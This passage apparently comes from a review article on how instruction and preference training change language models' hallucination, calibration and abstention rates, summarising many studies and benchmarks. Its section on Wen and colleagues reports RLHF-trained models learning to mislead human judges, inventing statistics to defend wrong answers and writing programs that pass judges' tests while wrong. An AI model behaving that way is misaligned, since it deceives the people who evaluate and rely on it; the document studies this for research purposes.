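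A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better. It reduced GPT-4o's failures to zero, though it also made the model decline one of the ten answerable questions. This only works if the model can follow the instruction. In a second test, Hintsanen gave three models 100 questions from *TruthfulQA* with no supporting text and counted anything but an abstention as a failure. When told to abstain, GPT-4o declined all 100, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo declined only 62. The gate blocked all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers.

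These tests are small, and they don't show that a developer can do without alignment training. An instruction works on GPT-4o largely because OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions. The gate depends less on that training, but it blocked answers to the *TruthfulQA* questions whether they were true or false. A model that may state only what a supplied text supports loses nearly everything it learned in pretraining. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues applied to GPT-5 loses less. It removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but the model has to answer every question twice, and the check can't detect an error that the model makes both times.

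If avoiding hallucination were the only goal, no model would need alignment training. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites random passages from an error-free training text. Their table of stored facts with a calculator is more useful, but it can't summarise a new document, explain an unfamiliar bill or answer questions outside the table. A system like this may be enough for a shop whose customers ask only about prices and opening hours.

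## How often models err before and after ordinary alignment training

Most people use chatbots that have been through instruction training and preference training (RLHF). To find out whether this training makes a model more accurate, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it, because separate products also differ in size, age and training text, any of which could explain why one gives fewer wrong answers.

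Comparisons since 2022 show mixed results. After ordinary alignment training, models made up less when working from a supplied text and often gave more correct answers. But they also declined fewer questions, became less well calibrated, and in some experiments lost facts they had learned earlier.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on example answers, then applied RLHF using contractors' rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts.

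The contractors also judged outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Some of these prompts were closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text or answering a question from it, where the output should contain only information from the text. GPT-3 made up information in 41 percent of its outputs on these tasks, and InstructGPT did so in 21 percent.

That is a large gain in faithfulness to a source, but it doesn't show whether InstructGPT would invent fewer birthdays. The researchers also had so few prompts of this kind that they pooled results from all three model sizes. Summaries and closed-domain questions made up less than 7 percent of the prompts in their ranking data, so the comparison leaves out most of what customers asked for.

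The InstructGPT paper tested factual accuracy with *TruthfulQA*, which is built around popular misconceptions. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative "about twice as often" as GPT-3, while the results section calls the improvement "small but significant". Both descriptions can be true if GPT-3 rarely gave such answers, because doubling a small share adds few percentage points. One version of the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

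Because Lin and colleagues had chosen many of the questions to be hard for GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the rest. InstructGPT still did better, but by a slightly smaller margin. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to decline rather than state a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

Part of the gain may come from something close to honesty training, since preference training can make a model more truthful if the raters value truth. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. They suspect that this also made InstructGPT hedge too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities.

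The contractors' caution didn't carry over to questions with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories and attributed one to "some experts", though it added that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers suspect their training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) similarly reports that alignment training improved a larger model, GPT-4, on measures of factuality. But on multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average, and OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining. These questions can't reveal much about hallucination, though, because a model that always picks one of the listed options never abstains or invents an answer.

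### More right answers and more wrong ones

When a model abstains less, it can give both more correct answers and more false ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found this pattern in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They call models "raw" before instruction or preference training and "shaped-up" afterwards. Three of the LLaMA models and six of the BLOOM models have both a raw and a shaped-up version of the same size, so the effect of later training can be separated from the effect of size.

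Zhou and colleagues set five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- solving anagrams
- naming the largest city within a given distance of a place
- answering science questions
- transforming information, for example by putting a patient's prescriptions in alphabetical order

The researchers worded each task in 15 ways and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Models with alignment training were correct more often than those without it, and rewording a question changed their answers less. But they also avoided far fewer questions, and this drop was larger than the gain in correct answers, so a larger share of their responses was incorrect.

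Suppose a raw model answers 20 questions in 100 correctly, gets 30 wrong and leaves 50 unanswered. After further training, it answers 40 correctly, gets 55 wrong and leaves 5 unanswered. Its accuracy has doubled, but its error rate has risen from 30 to 55 percent. As a share of the answers it gives, its errors have barely changed, from 60 to 58 percent. These invented figures show how a developer and a critic could both quote the same test accurately and disagree about whether the training helped.

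The loss of caution is probably smaller than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues count both explicit refusals and continuations that are not answers as avoidance. If a raw model responds to a sum by writing more sums, it counts as avoiding the question only because it never attempted an answer. Further training teaches the model to attempt questions, and some of its attempts will be wrong.

The change still matters to users, because a plausible wrong total is harder to spot than a page of irrelevant sums. In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers and found that the checkers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Users also can't assume that answers to easy questions are correct, because models that could add very long numbers sometimes failed on sums as simple as 3913 plus 92.

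The study doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Its LLaMA chat models were trained with RLHF, but developers fine-tuned the shaped-up BLOOM models on a mixture of tasks without human preferences. All the models also date from 2023 or earlier, and later training doesn't always have the effect the study found. GPT-5-mini, for example, abstained on more than half of the *SimpleQA* questions.

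### Errors that are harder to spot

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether answers were right separately from whether people thought they were. Their starting models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so any change was due to reinforcement learning alone.

In one task, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two preference models, one based on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

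In the other task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a preference model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest official tests. This imitated the quick checks that people had made in a pilot study.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and ten students to judge the programs, using 250 questions from each task. The judges had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program. They didn't know which version of the model had written each one, and they earned more for correct judgments.

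After reinforcement learning, the judges' approval rate for reading answers was 6.0 percentage points higher with the first preference model and 9.4 points higher with the second. Their approval rate for programs rose by 14.3 points. The share of answers or programs that were correct barely rose in any of the three cases.

To measure how persuasive the errors were, Wen and colleagues looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after the training. Judges accepted 41.0 percent of the wrong reading answers before training with the first preference model and 65.1 percent afterwards. When the training used the Chatbot Arena votes, the share rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

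The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs from the earlier model usually failed a judge's first test, but some from the trained model passed all of the judge's tests. Its programs were also harder to read, so judges had to rely more on testing.

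This result directly shows how raters' weaknesses can get into a model. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, agreed with them or were very long. A preference model trained on such ratings will score these qualities highly, and reinforcement learning will then make them more common. The error rate may stay about the same, as it did here, but people are more likely to accept each error as fact.

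The strict time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, since few people can check an argument against 5,000 tokens of text in three minutes. But Wen and colleagues point out that developers often rely on votes from anonymous users who spend even less time on each comparison.

The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing. The researchers built it from a pair of statements about whether the model was a helpful AI, not from examples of right and wrong programs, so its failure is weak evidence against the kind of knowledge signals Gao and colleagues found.

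### Training and calibration

Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Calibration is easy to study on such questions because the model's probability for each option is its confidence in that answer. It is harder to study on open questions because the same answer can be worded in several ways.

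In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the comparison to open questions and to many models with public weights. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70 percent.

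Researchers ran more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-trained models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a full sentence. Even those with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they got far fewer answers right. Many instruction-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

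These results agree with the finding for GPT-4, and a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps identify the cause. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so it still discourages overconfidence, whereas DPO doesn't reward the model for matching its confidence to its accuracy.

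Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why pretraining should calibrate whole answers even though it scores single tokens. An overconfident model could lower its loss by making its most likely answers less probable, but only if it can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word. They tested this by training small additions to several base models to predict how each model's answers would be distributed. The models that learned this easily were also better calibrated.

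A loss of calibration is not the same as a rise in errors, and reinforcement learning can cause one while reducing the other. Suppose a base model answers many questions that each have two possible answers. It gives its favourite a probability of 60 percent, and the favourite is right on 60 percent of the questions, so the model is calibrated. If a program samples its answers at a temperature of 1, the share it gets right is

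0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Now suppose reinforcement learning gives the model one point for each right answer. The model scores highest by always giving its most probable answer, which is right 60 percent of the time. Its error rate falls from 48 to 40 percent, but its confidence, measured by repeated sampling, is now 100 percent when it should be 60.

Before the training, asking the question several times would have produced different answers, which would have warned the user that the model might be wrong. Afterwards, the model gives the same answer every time, so the user gets no such warning. Checks that compare repeated answers should therefore become less informative as training makes models' answers more consistent, although the check that Kalai and colleagues applied to GPT-5 still worked well.

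Reasoning step by step can also worsen calibration, even in a base model. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned first. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 attempts was low because many attempts reached different wrong answers. Instruction-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder, competition-level problems. Neither kind of model can predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem, so the mechanism that calibrates direct answers doesn't apply.

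### When fine-tuning teaches new facts

Instruction data often contain facts that a model didn't learn in pretraining. The R-Tuning paper argued that training on such facts teaches a model to answer without any basis. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on new facts also starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result and looked for its cause.

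The researchers first asked a base model simple questions, such as which city is a country's capital, with several different sets of examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right. Then they trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts left out of the training.

In the first one or two passes through the data, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters learned how to answer questions in this format, and its accuracy on the left-out facts reached 93 percent. That accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model memorised the unknown facts. When the researchers trained the model only on known facts, its accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8 percent, so the drop came from the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

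One explanation is that the model had learned to answer whether or not it knew the answer. Another is that it had run out of capacity, so new facts displaced old ones. A third is that new facts interfere with similar old ones. To decide between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented facts about invented things. Some of these things had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a fictional city in Greece, and others had random codes.

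The realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, and the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The codes caused almost no forgetting, even when the researchers added a million new facts. A general habit of guessing or a lack of capacity should have done similar damage in both cases, so interference is the more likely explanation.

This doesn't refute the argument behind R-Tuning, because Kaplan and colleagues measured errors only on questions the model could answer before, and a habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions it never could. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that models also learn to guess, since fine-tuning on correct answers made their Llama model stop abstaining and err more often.

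Ordinary instruction training seems to do less damage to known facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. An automatic judge preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses 50.5 percent of the time, up from 38.8 percent for the base model. The model's accuracy on left-out facts fell from 82.0 to 79.5 percent.

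Two changes to the method prevented this loss. The first was to update only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the layers that contain its neurons. This raised accuracy on the left-out facts to 86.0 percent, but the judge preferred the responses only 47.2 percent of the time. The second was self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy. This raised accuracy to 85.2 percent, and the judge preferred the responses 52.3 percent of the time. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, self-distillation also let the model learn nearly all of them while its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by only about two points. So learning new facts doesn't have to make a model forget old ones, at least in models of this size.

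### Rewards that never pay for abstaining

Developers now often train models to reason by giving them mathematics problems and rewarding correct final answers. Under this kind of reward, "I don't know" usually counts as a failure. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this training affects how often models decline to answer.

Researchers trained four small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing. Before and after the training, they gave the models questions that have no answer, including 600 school mathematics problems that people had labelled as unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of these mathematics problems before the training and 8 percent afterwards. Refusals also fell in the other three models and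 on two other sets of unanswerable questions.

In one of the problems, someone erases a number from a row of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 and 7/17. The original puzzle can be solved because the numbers start at 1, but the researchers removed that detail. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. After this training, the same Qwen model declined to answer 85 percent of the 600 problems. It was less accurate than after the usual training, scoring 85 percent instead of 90 percent on a standard set of school problems and 50 percent instead of 57 percent on a set of 40 harder ones.

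Kalai and colleagues argue that exam-style marking encourages guessing, but their argument lacked a comparison of models trained under different marking schemes. Shi and colleagues help to fill this gap by coming close to such a comparison, although they changed some of the problems along with the reward.

It is less clear that their models learned to distinguish questions they can answer from those they can't. After the mixed training, the Qwen model also declined 99 percent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. But the only answerable questions the researchers tested it on were in mathematics, so it may also have declined factual questions it could have answered, as the variant of R-Tuning did with school mathematics. They also counted a response as a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in its answer box, so a model that explained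 what information was missing and then gave a conditional answer would have counted as hallucinating.

### Does reasoning training damage recall?

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that, in five families of models, the reasoning versions recalled facts better than the instruction-trained versions. This suggests that training on mathematics does not weaken a model's memory for facts, even if it makes the model less willing to decline to answer.

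The researchers think that reasoning training helps a model find facts it already has. Their main evidence is that instruction-trained models closed most of the gap when prompts guided them step by step through a hierarchy of categories. They also used reinforcement learning to train models on facts the models couldn't retrieve, and the models got better at recalling other, common facts. The training didn't include those other facts, so the models can't simply have memorised them from it.

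*Beyond Reasoning*, a later paper (2026), reports that reinforcement learning improves recall even when models have to answer simple factual questions immediately, with no documents or worked examples. The improvement therefore can't come only from models writing out their reasoning. This paper too attributes it to training making stored knowledge more accessible.

These findings seem to conflict with the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues observed, but the two methods train a model on different text. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate supplied answers, which may be new to it. Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model produced itself, so it mostly strengthens what the model could already do. Zhang and colleagues report a similar contrast for distilled models, which learn by imitating a reasoning model's output. These models often copied the habit of correcting themselves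 without learning to search their knowledge.

The findings of better recall and fewer refusals are also compatible, because the two studies used different questions. The recall tests asked questions whose answers the model might know, while Shi and colleagues used problems that had no answer. One model that Wei and colleagues trained with a right-or-wrong reward both gave more right answers and almost stopped abstaining.

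### Why the results differ

The table collects the comparisons. Where the researchers give the result as a direction or in a chart, it states the direction.

| | Model and later training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, instructions and RLHF | Outputs with invented content, closed-domain tasks | 41% | 21% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, RLHF | Right answers on multiple-choice exams | Equal on average | Equal on average |
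| Zhou and colleagues | LLaMA and BLOOM, various | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions, five tasks | Lower | Higher |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, RLHF on ratings of arguments | Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, RLHF on Chatbot Arena votes | Wrong answers that judges accepted | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder 7B, reward for passing two easy tests | Wrong programs that judges accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
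| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B, instructions and DPO | Calibration error | Lower | Higher |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Alpaca instructions | Right answers on facts the training left out | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 43.5% | 49.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, rewards for solving mathematics | Refusals on 600 unanswerable problems | 30% | 8% |
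| Zhang and colleagues | Five families, reasoning training | Right answers on factual recall | Lower | Higher |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In a closed-domain task, the answer is in the prompt, so a model can avoid inventing anything by following the instruction and staying close to the text, which instruction training teaches it to do. This training can't supply a birthday the model never learned, and when a question has no answer, a stronger tendency to follow instructions may make errors more likely.

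The way researchers prompt the base model also matters. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. A base model that responds this way will score badly even if it has the relevant knowledge, so some of the apparent gain from alignment training comes from learning the format. Kaplan and colleagues saw this effect when a short period of fine-tuning improved recall before the new facts began to damage it. Nakkiran and colleagues reduced the problem by putting five worked examples in every prompt to show the base model what kind of answer to give.

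The studies also differ in what they count as a failure. If a study measures only accuracy, training that replaces abstentions with a mixture of right and wrong answers will look like progress. Zhou and colleagues counted wrong answers separately, so the same kind of change looked like a loss of reliability. Shi and colleagues counted every answer as a failure, because none of their test questions could be answered.

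"Alignment training" can reward quite different things. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to value admissions of uncertainty, the Chatbot Arena votes recorded which reply users liked, and the mathematics rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right. Wen and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating their reinforcement learning with a reward for actual correctness instead of one that imitated human judgment. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled the judges far less often.

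## How often aligned models still err, by kind of task

Most of the comparisons of models before and after alignment training used small or older models. Tests of newer chatbots measure how often the finished product errs, but they rarely include the matching base models, so they usually can't measure how much the training helped. Error rates depend heavily on the task. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family got about 1 percent of their claims wrong on one test of long answers, while GPT-5 had an average error rate of 72 percent on another.

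### Short factual questions from memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests recall with a set of short questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. An automated agent wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The company tried them on leading models to make sure the questions were hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong.

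The models have no web search or documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorts the responses, and the hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. This is wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly, so a model can lower it by declining more questions without knowing any more.

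The table compares this rate with the other two ways of counting wrong answers. The figures for the first three models come from the 2025 paper, and The Decoder reported those for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final one leaves out partially correct answers.

| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
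|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |

Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but only because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5. GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate of the four, yet its answers are the most likely to be right.

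A small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent, on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. Of every 100 questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to one and a partial answer or none to the other 99.

Jackson and colleagues also calculate a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. A model that declines every question scores zero, and only three of the 36 models they tested did better. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so this doesn't mean that most chatbots are wrong more often than right in ordinary use.

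### The latest results

In October 2026 the company launched a new version with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that models now answer too easily, so most models score lower than before, and rates from the two versions aren't comparable. According to Artificial Analysis, each model still answers every question once and without tools.

In the results Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed at the start of November 2026, a different model led on each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was right most often, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score. The words in brackets in the table are effort settings. Figures marked "about" or "at most", or given as a range, are calculated from the published figures.

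| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most 49% | 4% | 2–4% | at most 46 |

Fable was right on 68 of every 100 questions, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46. It therefore gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions it didn't get right. Argon answered only 4 percent of the questions wrong, but its net score was below Fable's, which ranked third. This means Argon was right on at most about half of the questions, not 96 percent, and must have declined or only partly answered roughly half. Its low error rate is still impressive, since a model has to separate what it knows from what it doesn't to be right that often with so few errors.

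*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a news report from November, wrongly presents 4.2 percent as the share of factual questions on which Carbon hallucinated. Artificial Analysis listed Carbon at 11 percent and Argon at 4, and neither figure is a share of all questions. The report may have confused the two models, although it refers to an update on 7 November and doesn't state which setting it means.

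The company also publishes some of the questions, so developers could in principle train on them. Across 86 models, net scores on the published questions were on average within 0.2 points of those on the private ones, so there was no sign of such training when the new version launched.

Kalai and colleagues complained that mainstream leaderboards give no credit for abstaining, but this one now does. The test makes up 15 percent of the company's overall intelligence index, with two-thirds of that weight on right answers and one-third on a low hallucination rate. A developer who wants a higher ranking therefore has some reason to teach a model to decline to answer, but a stronger reason to teach it more facts.

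### Long conversations with citations

People also ask chatbots for explanations with sources, and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests such conversations with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from articles published up to 2023, half of them cited more than 1,000 times and half cited between 5 and 30 times.

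A second language model, in the user's role, generates two follow-up questions based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

To keep costs down, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three fields other than programming and checked five claims from each answer, or up to 1,500 claims per field. A claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source couldn't be found or didn't support it. In programming, where answers rarely cite sources, they checked all 600 answers in full. An answer failed if it installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the data library pandas.

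The table gives the resulting rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
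| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the configurations tested. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes its result as hallucination in about 30 percent of cases. A "case" is one claim in three of the fields and a whole answer in the fourth, so the average is neither a rate per claim nor a rate per answer.

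The rates without search also overstate how often the models say something untrue. A model that describes a treatment correctly but cites the wrong guideline has hallucinated under these rules, because the source doesn't support the claim. Even a doctor who knows the right dose may not remember which document recommends it. The test measures whether a reader could rely on the citations. In medicine and research, a reader mostly could not rely on the ones Opus 4.5 gave without search.

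The judge is a language model, GPT-5-mini, which searches the web and reads the cited documents in full. Two postgraduates checked just over 120 claims from ten research answers by hand. The judge agreed with them on whether the source was correct for 97.0 percent of claims, and on whether the source supported the claim for 87.9 percent. The postgraduates agreed with each other about support for 92.5 percent. Because the judge and the postgraduates disagreed about support on roughly one claim in eight, a gap of a few points between two models isn't informative, but the gap between 84 and 30 percent is far too large to be due to the judge.

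Within a family of models, the larger ones erred less often. Without search, GPT-5-nano had an average error rate of 85.1 percent, GPT-5-mini 75.9 and GPT-5 71.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 79.5 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.6 and Opus 60.0.

More reasoning had a less consistent effect. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 percent with reasoning off, 28.8 at the low setting, 33.5 at medium and 25.7 at high. Opus 4.5's rate was about 45 percent at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more also write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

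### Invented sources and unsupported claims

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it exists but doesn't support the claim. The second failure is harder to catch because a search will find the source, and only reading it will reveal the mistake. In one example, a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the real paper that introduced the test. That paper requires answers that don't change over time.

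For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report each of the two failures as a share of all claims checked, and a claim can fail in both ways.

| | Source missing or wrong | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

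Search removed most reference errors (missing or wrong sources) for both models. It also reduced unsupported claims, by 22 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 54 for Opus. For Opus, unsupported claims fell by more percentage points than reference errors did, but by a smaller proportion, so The Decoder's statement that they fell much less is true only in proportional terms.

Most of the remaining errors are of the kind that is harder to catch, in which a claim cites a source that doesn't support it. Opus with search had an overall error rate of 29.6 percent on these questions, and nearly all of its errors were of this kind. This may be partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may then have only a title and a short extract and make up the rest, as with the invented birthday, but with a genuine reference attached.

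Claude may have scored better than GPT partly because it chose simpler sources, so the large difference between them doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in honesty. Claude cited many more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers. Encyclopaedia articles are easier to open and summarise correctly, but a researcher who reads the sources might still prefer the papers.

Search didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5 to 35.6 percent, and Opus's rate on programming rose from 25.7 to 29.0 percent. Both increases are small enough to be chance, given about 1,500 claims in one case and 600 answers in the other. But neither case shows the large improvement seen in medicine and research, although GPT-5.2's rate on programming halved.

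Search looks much more effective on simple questions. Fan and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-5-thinking with search answered 95.1 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, though about 3 percent of the test's reference answers may themselves be wrong. When a question has one short answer, a web page often states it. Explaining how a statistical method handles missing data requires several documents, and each sentence of the explanation could misstate one of them.

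### Errors carried into later turns

In the legal conversations, error rates rose with each turn. The model receives the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, each time it writes, and between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in first answers reappeared in later ones. Zhang, Press and colleagues found similar snowballing over the shorter span of a single answer.

But carried-over references can't explain all of the increase, because at least 80 percent of the wrong references from the first turn did not reappear. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer detail than opening ones, and models are less accurate on details. Fan and colleagues could have separated the two causes by running the conversations with the early mistakes corrected, but they didn't.

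In programming, the rates fell over the three turns. The conversations started with broad requests to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which left less to invent. A long conversation is therefore not inherently risky, and a user who keeps asking for more detail with sources is at greater risk than one correcting a short program.

### Obscure things and things that don't exist

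The researchers also tested when models abstain, using 350 brief questions that didn't call for long answers or citations. Some asked about invented artworks and research papers. Others asked about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Both kinds of question used the same wording.

Models were more likely to decline when asked about something that didn't exist, and more likely to make up an answer when asked about something real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title doesn't appear in the training text, whereas an obscure one appears just enough to make an answer seem possible.

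That agrees well with the mechanism Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switched off the default refusal even though the model lacked the fact. It is also a reason to distrust tests that use only nonexistent things. A model can pass them by recognising that a name is strange, and still invent the contents of a real paper that few people have read.

GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning on than off, especially on the obscure items. DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with reasoning on. The effect of reasoning on abstention probably depends on what the developer rewarded, since Shi and colleagues found that rewarding models for solving mathematics made them abstain less.

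### Developers' own figures

The error rates that developers publish for their own models tend to be lower than the ones above. The 1 percent at the start of this comparison, for example, comes from OpenAI's documentation for the GPT-5 family. It is the error rate on LongFact, a test in which a program splits long answers into single claims and checks each one. The models had no web search.

Fan and colleagues quote the figure but didn't repeat the test. Their much higher rate for GPT-5 comes from a different test, *HalluHard*, so it neither confirms nor refutes the figure. LongFact covers topics that are well documented on the web, and answers don't need citations. *HalluHard* covers obscure details, and a true claim counts as an error if it cites the wrong source. A GPT-5 user with a question about a famous subject should expect an error rate closer to LongFact's, and a lawyer who needs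 a citation should expect one closer to *HalluHard*'s.

Measured error rates also depend on how the claims are checked. Researchers commonly score LongFact with a program that searches the web but reads only the short extracts in the search results. It can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is further down the page, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. On the claims that the postgraduates checked, the program's verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched theirs 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent for the judge that reads whole documents.

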